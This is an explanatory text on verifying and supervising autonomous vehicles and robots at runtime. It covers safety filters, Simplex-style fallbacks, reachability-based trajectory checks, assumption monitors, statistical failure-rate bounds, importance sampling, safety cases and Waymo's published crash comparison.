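With b = 5, w = 10 and α = 5, the car may accelerate at up to 7.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 15 metres, which hardly restricts it. At 12 metres it may not accelerate at all, at 11 it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 10 it must brake fully. The filter passes on the planner's acceleration if it is within the limit and otherwise substitutes the limit. The inequality assumes continuous adjustment, so a controller that acts at intervals needs an extra margin.

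A robot with many motors can be adjusted in many ways, so its filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the smallest acceptable adjustment. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists two drawbacks of filters: this computation and chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids the optimisation, but the learned controller can operate only within the region from which the fallback is known to recover. The researchers enlarged this region by choosing between several fallback controllers according to the situation, and their robot remained safe when they injected faults.

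### Checking a trajectory against every legal movement

In traffic, whether a state is recoverable depends on what other road users do next. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff check each plan while the car is driving. An ordinary planner first produces an intended trajectory, usually based on the most likely movements of other road users. The verifier then computes everywhere each of those road users could legally be over the next few seconds, a reachable set restricted by traffic law.

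The intended trajectory may be safe for only part of its length. The verifier finds the last moment at which the car could still escape and attaches a fail-safe trajectory there, either braking or swerving. The fail-safe trajectory must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, for instance at a safe following distance. While the car drives the first part, the software tries to verify a new plan. If verification fails, the car continues with the old plan, including the fail-safe trajectory. The induction is the same as before but applies to whole trajectories instead of single actions.

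Pek and Althoff carried out 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series. In one test, they used a malicious planner that chose random speeds and steered from side to side, and they placed a foam car in its path. The verifier stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In another test, the BMW swerved to avoid a simulated car that cut in and braked. In a third, it swerved to avoid a foam pedestrian that stood at the roadside while its steps into the road were simulated. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three cases, and the BMW remained safe in all 127 drives.

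To measure how often the verifier would intervene in real traffic, they recorded people driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich and treated each driver's actions as the intended trajectory. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6 percent:

| Reason for the failed check | Checks | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
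| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | false alarm |
| Solver failed to find an existing escape | 14 | false alarm |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | false alarm |

Better maps and traffic rules would remove many of the false alarms. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. But at the route's average speed, this slowdown means braking at about 2 metres per second squared, which many passengers would feel. A replay of recorded traffic also cannot show how the drivers behind would have reacted.

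The guarantee depends on other road users behaving legally. Pek and Althoff's prediction can adapt to a road user who breaks a rule, but the theorem, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, guarantees only that the automated car will not cause a collision.

Verification time depends on the number of nearby vehicles, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, compute a quick, conservative answer first and refine it if time remains. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, so the verifier does not have to find the fail-safe trajectory itself.

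### The cost in performance

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of supervision on a learned driver called TransFuser++ in the CARLA simulator. They made the driver ignore a parked obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unsupervised car hit it in all ten runs, while the supervised cars always stopped in time.

In the next test, the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The learned driver alone completed the route in all ten runs. With an earlier supervisor, Perception Simplex, the car finished only once, because the supervisor could not determine which lane the obstacle was in and stopped the car. The newer Synergistic Simplex uses the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries, and it only releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane. With this supervisor, the car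 finished seven of the ten runs. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either supervisor, compared with 10.5 seconds without one.

Using a learned estimate inside a verified supervisor is controversial because a mistake in the estimate could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds even if obstacle detection fails, as long as lane detection works. Their supervisor uses no information from components that feed the learned obstacle detector, since one fault there could defeat both the detector and the supervisor. They also argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger with or without a supervisor.

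However, TransFuser++ uses the same network and sensor data to estimate both lanes and obstacles. Glare could make it miss an obstacle and misplace the lane boundary at once, and the supervisor might then release the accelerator when it should brake. The theorem does not cover this case. Bansal and colleagues calculate that when both kinds of detection fail, the new design is at least as risky as the old one, though no riskier than having no supervisor.

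Letting the planner revise an unsafe plan can also reduce needless stops. In a separate simulation, the supervisor sent the obstacle's location back to the planner and intervened only if the revised plan was still unsafe. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

### Supervisors in commercial vehicles

The robotaxi operator Waymo divides the work similarly. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model produces trajectories on board the car, and a separate validation layer verifies them. The chip company NVIDIA supplies Halos, a safety system for automated vehicles. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief shows the vehicle's controls receiving either a validated plan from an end-to-end driving model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

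These designs resemble Simplex, but "verify" and "validate" in a company's technical description may not mean mathematical proof. A layer that checks a trajectory against only the most likely movements of nearby vehicles provides much weaker assurance than one that checks it against every legal movement. To assess such a layer, an outsider would also need to know which sensors it uses and whether the driving model uses the same ones.

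### Monitoring the assumptions

A supervisor can enforce the bound only while its assumptions hold. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, points out that a monitor for the requirement alone cannot detect a broken assumption. For example, a following distance chosen for a dry road may look safe on ice until the car has to brake. Aniculăesei proposes writing down each assumption during design and deriving a separate monitor from it, and has tried this on a service robot in a hospital ward and on software that estimates a vehicle's speed.

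Fulton and Platzer's method can generate such a monitor from the equations of motion. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared, with a disturbance of up to 1 in either direction. After 0.1 seconds, its speed should be between 9.3 and 9.5 metres per second. If the measured speed is 9.7, the brakes are delivering only about half the expected deceleration, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor detects the ice only after the car has started braking on it.

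For assumptions about the wider surroundings, Fremont and colleagues describe a technique that uses the vehicle's design and models of its sensors to derive a condition on sensor readings under which the vehicle is certain to be safe. They consider the main difficulties to be obtaining accurate sensor models and keeping the false-alarm rate low.

Engineers can also look for conditions that nobody listed. One method measures how far a new image is from the training images, usually by comparing the values they produce inside the network. Another trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Bansal and colleagues note that estimates of a network's uncertainty can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee. For example, several networks trained on moose might all use the ground to judge distance and agree on the wrong distance for a hopping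 kangaroo.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose it checks once a minute, recognises 95 percent of unfamiliar conditions and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones as unfamiliar. If 1 minute in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in 100,000 minutes of driving it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and miss 5 unfamiliar minutes. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

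Missed alarms count towards ε, the permitted probability of failure. If an assumption fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 95 percent of failures in time, a failure goes uncaught about once in 200,000 hours. But the 95 percent has to come from tests, and engineers can test only the unfamiliar conditions they have thought of. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that runtime monitors in the space-debris project mentioned earlier detected faults in the grasping robot, but the researchers had injected those faults themselves.

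### When stopping is dangerous

Nesti and colleagues' rover can stop in its corridor and wait until an operator allows it to continue, but a car that stops on a motorway becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve.

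The definition of safety used in a proof can leave out this danger. When Pek and Althoff's car brakes in its own lane, the verifier ignores vehicles behind it, since the law requires them to keep a safe distance. In the pedestrian test, the car swerved into the neighbouring lane and stopped there. This satisfied the specification, but on a busy road it would have left a stationary car in a traffic lane.

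Engineers could require the car to reach the hard shoulder or a lay-by before stopping, but the fallback would then have to work for much longer. Braking from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared takes 5 seconds, while driving to a lay-by 500 metres away at 15 metres per second takes 33 seconds. The car has to steer and avoid other traffic all that time, which may be impossible if a failed sensor triggered the fallback. The car therefore needs several fallbacks, with stopping in the lane as a last resort.

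Fremont and colleagues suggest that a fallback may have to break a minor rule to satisfy a more important one, for example by parking where parking is forbidden. They also mention handing control to a person in the vehicle or at a remote station, though the car has to stay safe until that person responds. In some places the monitor can prevent the problem by acting earlier, for example by keeping the car from entering a level crossing unless there is room for it to stop on the other side.

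Some machines cannot stop safely without first doing something else. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection drone that must fly back along the same route and make a controlled landing if it loses its signal. Nesti and colleagues' balancing rod falls over if its motor stops, so the fallback must keep it balanced.

A two-legged robot has the same difficulty. In a common simplified model, the robot is an upside-down pendulum that pivots on its supporting foot. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the foot, an uncorrected lean can grow almost threefold every 0.3 seconds. To come to rest from a forward speed v, the robot has to place its foot a distance v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where z is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 metre per second, this is about 30 centimetres.

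On a level floor, a legged robot usually has room to take a step to regain its balance. On a staircase, a stair may be less than 30 centimetres deep, the next one down is lower, and a person or a toy may be in the way. Locking the joints or cutting the power could make the robot fall down the stairs. Before each step, its monitor therefore has to check that the robot will be able to reach a foothold from which it can regain its balance. If the monitor cannot confirm this at the top of the stairs, the robot should stay there, where it can stand still.

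## Estimating how often the bound will be broken

A monitor that catches 95 percent of broken assumptions still misses 5 percent, so a bounded specification usually needs a permitted chance of failure, ε, and a confidence level, 1 − δ. Engineers have to support both numbers with data, and they rarely have enough for a very safe machine.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a machine breaks its bound with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. A trial might be an hour of driving or one encounter with a cyclist. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run of successes would be very lucky, so engineers rule out any p that would make the run less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

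(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. Medical researchers call the 3/n limit the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

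A thousand successes give a limit of 0.3 percent. The true p may be much lower, but a thousand trials are too few to show that. If one of the n trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use, so a thousand trips down one quiet street are poor evidence of how often a vehicle will break the bound in a city.

A count of failures can mislead if the log does not record which kind of failure occurred. A supervisor can fail by braking when it should not or by not braking when it should, and some logs record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. To classify a case where the car braked and nothing happened,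 someone has to reconstruct, usually in a simulator, what would have happened without braking.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Crash records can therefore provide enough evidence about injuries long before they provide enough about deaths.

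A good car can also fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. After a death, engineers need more miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before engineers could estimate its death rate to within 20 percent.

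Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand a target of one fatal accident in a billion hours. Meeting this target is far harder to demonstrate because it takes 3 billion hours without a fatal accident, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation by one car. A fleet of 100,000 cars could accumulate those hours in 3.4 years if they never stopped and nobody changed their software.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. To have even odds that the program will run for another billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without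 one.

### Hoeffding's bound and conformal prediction

The 3/n rule applies when every trial succeeds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, covers the average of any quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a trip that a robot spends waiting. For n independent trials under the same conditions, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≤ observed average + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

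The quantity doesn't have to meet any other conditions. Suppose a car breaks its bound in 50 of 10,000 independent simulated drives, a rate of 0.5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the square-root term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is at most 1.7 percent.

This generality makes the bound loose for rare failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures, gives a limit of 0.63 percent for the same data. If none of the 10,000 drives had failed, Hoeffding's limit would still be 1.2 percent, compared with 0.03 percent from the 3/n rule. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take 1.5 trillion drives without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, and 3 million using the 3/n rule.

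Conformal prediction bounds the next observation rather than an average. Engineers can use it to set the error limit in a perception contract. Suppose they record the largest error in the measured gap on each of 999 drives. They set the limit at the 990th smallest of these errors, say 1.8 metres. The method then guarantees that the largest error on the next drive will be at most 1.8 metres with probability at least 99 percent.

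The proof assumes that the 999 recorded drives and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 drives are equally likely. The next drive's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is among the 990 smallest with probability 990/1,000, and in that case it does not exceed the limit. The errors can have any distribution.

The 99 percent is an average over all the sets of 999 drives that the engineers might have recorded, and their own set may have been unusually easy. If the drives are independent, the limit they chose has about a 5 percent chance of failing on more than 1.6 percent of future drives. To be at least 95 percent confident that their own limit holds on 99 percent of drives, they should use the 995th smallest error instead. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes such stronger guarantees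 as having two layers of probability, one for the prediction and one for the random sample.

Both methods need data. A conformal limit that holds with probability 99.9999 percent requires at least 999,999 drives. Russell and colleagues similarly complained that the guarantees of statistical learning theory mostly assume independent data from a fixed source and even then need prohibitively large samples.

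### When conditions change after calibration

All these limits depend on the machine meeting the same mixture of conditions in use as it did in the trials. Suppose a car's error exceeds its limit on 0.1 percent of dry drives and 5 percent of wet ones. In a summer when a tenth of drives are wet, this happens on about 0.6 percent of drives overall, which is within the 1 percent allowed by the calibration. In a winter when half the drives are wet, it happens on about 2.6 percent, even though the network and the car haven't changed. Recording another million summer drives wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only make the engineers more certain of the summer rate.

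The machine can cause the change itself. Engineers might calibrate the camera on recordings of human drivers who follow other cars at 60 metres. If the automated car then follows at 39 metres, the vehicles ahead appear larger and hide more of the road, and such situations are rare in the recordings. Recalibrating with the new controller helps, but it produces a new error limit, which may change the controller's following distance again.

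If engineers know how the mixture has changed, they can correct for it. With separate failure rates for wet and dry roads, for example, they can calculate the winter rate before winter comes. They can also allow for some unfamiliar drives. If at most 2 percent of future drives are of a kind missing from the recordings, and the rest follow the old pattern, the failure rate rises by at most 2 percentage points, even if every unfamiliar drive fails. But justifying the 2 percent limit requires evidence beyond the old recordings.

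### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. In importance sampling, engineers simulate from an altered distribution and correct for the difference by multiplying each result by a weight equal to the event's real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose a car ahead brakes very hard in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the automated car hits it in 1 percent of those cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is one in a million, so an ordinary simulation needs about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the engineers make half the cars ahead brake very hard, the simulation needs only 20,000 encounters to produce the same number, which is 5,000 times fewer. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which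 is again one in a million.

Importance sampling saves effort on the dangers that engineers have thought of, but it can miss others. A single crash in an ordinary encounter, where the car ahead braked gently, would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Such a crash may well not appear in 20,000 encounters, and then the estimate looks precise but is far too low.

Importance sampling is also difficult to use in traffic, because its efficiency falls exponentially as the number of altered variables grows. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, address this by altering only a few variables. Most of the simulated vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do, and only a selected vehicle makes a hostile move at a selected moment. They justify this with American figures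 for 2018, in which 91.5 percent of fatal injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. In motorway simulations, their method estimated accident rates as accurately as ordinary simulation but several orders of magnitude faster. Later work using a similar approach, with a real car on test tracks among simulated traffic, reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

The result is only as realistic as the traffic model. Feng and colleagues built theirs from recordings of dry motorways in daylight, so the accident rates they estimated apply to those conditions.

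Another technique, subset simulation, reaches a rare event in stages. An engineer might first find the runs in which the gap falls below 10 metres, then start new runs from those to find ones in which it falls below 5, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the collision has a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand runs can be enough to estimate it. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, already use similar techniques but say these are limited when scenarios have many variables.

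Learned adversaries can find failures without estimating how often they happen. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how a commercial planner for self-driving trucks responds when another vehicle cuts in. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary simulations with random errors, the truck never crashed, which by the 3/n rule shows only that it crashes in at most 0.15 percent of such cut-ins. A program trained by reinforcement learning to choose harmful errors then caused a crash in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. A generative model retrained repeatedly on the most dangerous errors it had produced caused crashes in 3.1 percent.

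Neither percentage is a crash rate for the truck. The reinforcement learner relied on extremely improbable errors and kept finding the same kind of failure. The generative model found fewer crashes, but they were more varied and much more plausible. In four of its nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. This helps the people who have to repair the planner, but estimating a crash probability would require weighting each crash by how likely its errors are on a real truck.

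### From the simulator to the road

An estimate from a simulator is an estimate about the simulator. To carry it over to the road, engineers can run the same scenarios in both and count the cases in which the simulated car was safe and the real one was not. Then

chance of failure on the road ≤ chance of failure in simulation + chance that the simulator wrongly shows a safe run

Suppose importance sampling estimates the first term at one in a million, and 300 matched runs on a test track produce no wrongly safe result. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the second term, ten thousand times the first. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 3 million real runs, which is the testing the simulator was supposed to replace.

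The correction works better for common events. Engineers can estimate a rate from a very large number of simulations and add the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched runs. Suppose a car brakes needlessly in 5 percent of runs, and the simulated and track results differ in 2 percent, about equally often in each direction. A thousand matched runs then give about as precise an estimate as 2,400 track runs without simulation. For rare crashes, engineers can compare a continuous quantity such as the smallest gap and require an extra margin in simulation. Even then, 300 matched runs cannot rule out a much larger simulator error in 1 case in 100.

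### Starting from prior evidence

The RAND calculation assumes no knowledge of a car before its first mile. Engineers usually know something, for example that the car has a simple, verified supervisor. Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities as evidence arrives. However, starting probabilities chosen for convenience may imply beliefs about the failure rate that nobody can defend.

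In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only a few statements and assume the worst about everything else. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent sure that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The least favourable starting point consistent with this is, in effect, a 90 percent chance that the car is exactly 100 times as safe and a 10 percent chance that it is very slightly worse than a human. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human are then 9 to 1, and the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 percent sure.

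Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds of the safer possibility. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about exp(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates per mile. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10 percent sure at the start, reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles.

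"95 percent" means different things in the two calculations. In the RAND calculation, a car worse than the benchmark would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. In the Bayesian one, the assessor believes there is a 95 percent chance that the car meets the benchmark, given the starting opinion. The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from that opinion, so it is justified only if the initial 90 percent was. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such opinions can be justified for extreme targets. If engineers want even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe in those odds before they begin.

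### Adding up the risks

Proof can reduce the part of the risk that needs statistics. In the simplest case, the bound can fail only if an assumption fails. But a car can also cause harm that the proof does not cover, such as a collision with the traffic behind, which the car-following theorem ignores. A second term allows for this:

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(harm while all assumptions hold)

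As before, the first term is at most the sum for the individual assumptions, even if they tend to fail together.

Here is an invented example for a car that follows others on a motorway. Each measured limit has 99 percent confidence, so a count of zero gives a limit of 4.6/n.

| Source of risk | Evidence | Limit per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² | none in 4.6 million hours | 1 |
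| Measured gap is wrong by over 2 metres for more than 0.3 seconds | none in 460,000 hours | 10 |
| Own brakes deliver less than 6 m/s² | none in 2.3 million hours | 2 |
| Assumptions hold, but the car brakes needlessly and a driver behind hits it | at most 1 needless stop in 2,000 hours, and at most 1 in 500 of these causes a collision | 1 |
| Total | | 14 |

The chance of harm is at most 14 in a million per hour, or once in about 71,000 hours. The table relies on five measured limits, each with at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so the total holds with at least 95 percent confidence.

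A direct test would support the same total with about 214,000 harmless hours, fewer than the table uses for the gap alone. But with the sum, human-driven cars can supply the recordings of braking, which remain usable when the planner changes. The table also shows where better evidence would help most.

The gap error makes up most of the total, but it matters only if the car ahead brakes sharply during those few moments. If further measurements showed that this happens in at most 1 case in 100, the second row would fall from 10 to 0.1 and the total to 4.1. The engineers would have to measure how often cars brake sharply during gap errors rather than in general, because low sun could cause both the errors and the braking.

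Multiplying probabilities is the only way to reach one in a billion with a realistic amount of data, but many arguments fail at this step. Suppose two obstacle detectors each miss an obstacle with probability 1 in 100,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss it once in 10 billion cases. But if half of each detector's failures occur in a rare fog that covers 1 case in 10,000 and makes each detector miss 5 percent of obstacles, both fail about once in 4 million cases, 2,500 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software written by separate teams. An input that makes one version fail is probably a difficult one, so it is more likely to make the other fail too. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure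 rates.

Multiplying failure rates is sounder when the system has a fallback controller. If the planner needs the fallback once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails in at most 1 of every 100,000 such emergencies, the combination fails at most once in a billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating that fallback failure rate takes 300,000 emergencies without a failure, which at 10 seconds each take only 833 hours to run. The calculation doesn't assume independence, but it does require the test emergencies to be a fair sample of those the planner really causes. A fair sample is hard to get because the planner has caused few emergencies.

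### ScenicProver

Adding up risks by hand easily leads to mistakes, such as a proof that relies on a slightly different limit from the one the engineers measured. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines the risks formally. An engineer divides the machine into components and writes a contract for each, with an assumption and a guarantee. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked by Lean, simulations, or a stated assumption with a probability and a confidence level. The tool combines the contracts and lists the evidence for the final claim.

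Its main rule restates the sum from the previous section. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently.

One example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate however wrong the camera is, because it is either one of the two guaranteed readings or a camera reading that lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof covered 35 percent of the simulated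 scenarios, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65 percent.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59 percent, at 99.8 percent confidence. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a bound of 91.55 percent, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The proofs covered 53 percent of scenarios, and the bound rose from 99.61 to 99.81 percent. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took considerable time. Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

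A guarantee that allows failure in up to 1 scenario in 18 falls far short of what a road vehicle needs. The sensors were also simple simulations with invented guarantees, and Vin and colleagues leave the differences between simulation and the real world to future work. They do show that a partial proof can get a stronger guarantee from the same amount of testing, without verifying the camera's neural network.

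### When the software changes

Strictly, every software update restarts the count. This matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, an attempt to repair one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

Software engineers sometimes extrapolate from the trend in failures across updates instead. This works for modest targets, but with diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking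 over from the software. They recommend using the forecasts to plan tests, but warn that fewer takeovers don't prove the car is safer.

Another reply is that an update changes only part of the machine. With ScenicProver, engineers need to repeat the tests and proofs only for the components that changed. If a car's safety depends mainly on its supervisor, its overall failure rate may stay roughly constant when the planner changes. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation, but point out that a new planner causes different kinds of emergencies. A fallback that handled all the old planner's emergencies may not handle the new one's. A worst-case proof of the fallback avoids this problem because it covers every emergency its assumptions allow, however often each occurs.

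Old evidence may also keep part of its value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Their assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, since difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of the total instead of 14. Under the least favourable opinion consistent with this, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but Salako and Muhammad cite related studies that carry evidence over when there is reason to think the new version is an improvement.

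Manufacturers can also limit how far ahead they need to predict. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases a vehicle in stages and at each stage claims safety only for a short period ahead. The rule from Littlewood and Strigini shows why this is easier. After a million hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability of a failure at one half for the next million hours, but at only about 1 percent for the next 10,000. A company could let a few cars run an update for those 10,000 hours, then use the result to justify a larger release. The first cars have no such record, so their passengers depend on the simulations, the proofs and whatever evidence the company has carried over from the old version.

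## Judging the evidence for an automated vehicle

Before a company lets even a few cars carry passengers, it has to combine its proofs, measurements and assumptions into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

One claim about an automated taxi might be that it causes at most 20 injury crashes per million hours of driving on the surface streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour and without snow. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is at most one injury crash every 1.25 million miles.

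### A safety case for one claim

The argument for this claim could have ten parts. The numbers are invented, and the engineers hold each measured limit at 99 percent confidence.

| Part of the argument | Status | Limit per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The definition of "causing" a crash covers the crashes that matter | Assumed | |
| 2. If parts 3 to 7 hold, the supervisor never lets the car cause a crash of any kind in the model | Proved | 0 |
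| 3. The car on the road has the software and hardware described in the proof | Assumed | |
| 4. Other road users stay within the assumed limits on speed and braking | Measured | 3 |
| 5. Perception errors stay within the perception contract | Measured | 8 |
| 6. The brakes and steering work at least as well as the proof assumes | Measured | 1 |
| 7. The car stays in its operational design domain, or its monitor notices in time that it has left | Measured | 5 |
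| 8. The car seldom causes crashes of kinds missing from the model | Measured | 3 |
| 9. Future driving resembles the driving in the measurements | Assumed | |
| 10. The total is at most 20 | Proved from the other parts | 20 |

The case includes Part 7 because verification guarantees safety only within the specified domain, as Fremont and colleagues point out. Suppose the car leaves its domain at most once in 2,000 hours, for example because snow starts to fall, and its monitor misses at most 1 departure in 100. Unnoticed departures then happen at most 5 times per million hours. To support the figure of 1 in 100 with 99 percent confidence, engineers need about 460 recorded departures, all of them caught by the monitor. The whole case uses six measured limits, including two in Part 7. If each holds with 99 percent confidence, the total holds with at least 94 percent confidence.

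The assumed parts have no numbers, so the total of 20 leaves out any doubt about them. Part 1 requires a definition of when a crash is the car's fault, and a court might not use the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Engineers can support part 3 by checking the installed software and inspecting the sensors, but a camera that works loose a month later would still make it false.

Part 9 is the hardest to defend, because cities change. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on the safety of automated driving, that manufacturers should keep checking their assumptions after release, update the car when an assumption fails, and in severe cases take the fleet off the road until they have fixed the problem.

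### Waymo's record on city streets

A company whose cars have driven far enough can also measure the crash rate directly. Waymo has published a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel through June 2026. Its cars drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. This gives the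 number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use an exact method for counts of rare events and leave out sampling error in the human figures, which makes little difference because those figures are based on billions of miles. The last interval is the widest because it depends on only three crashes.

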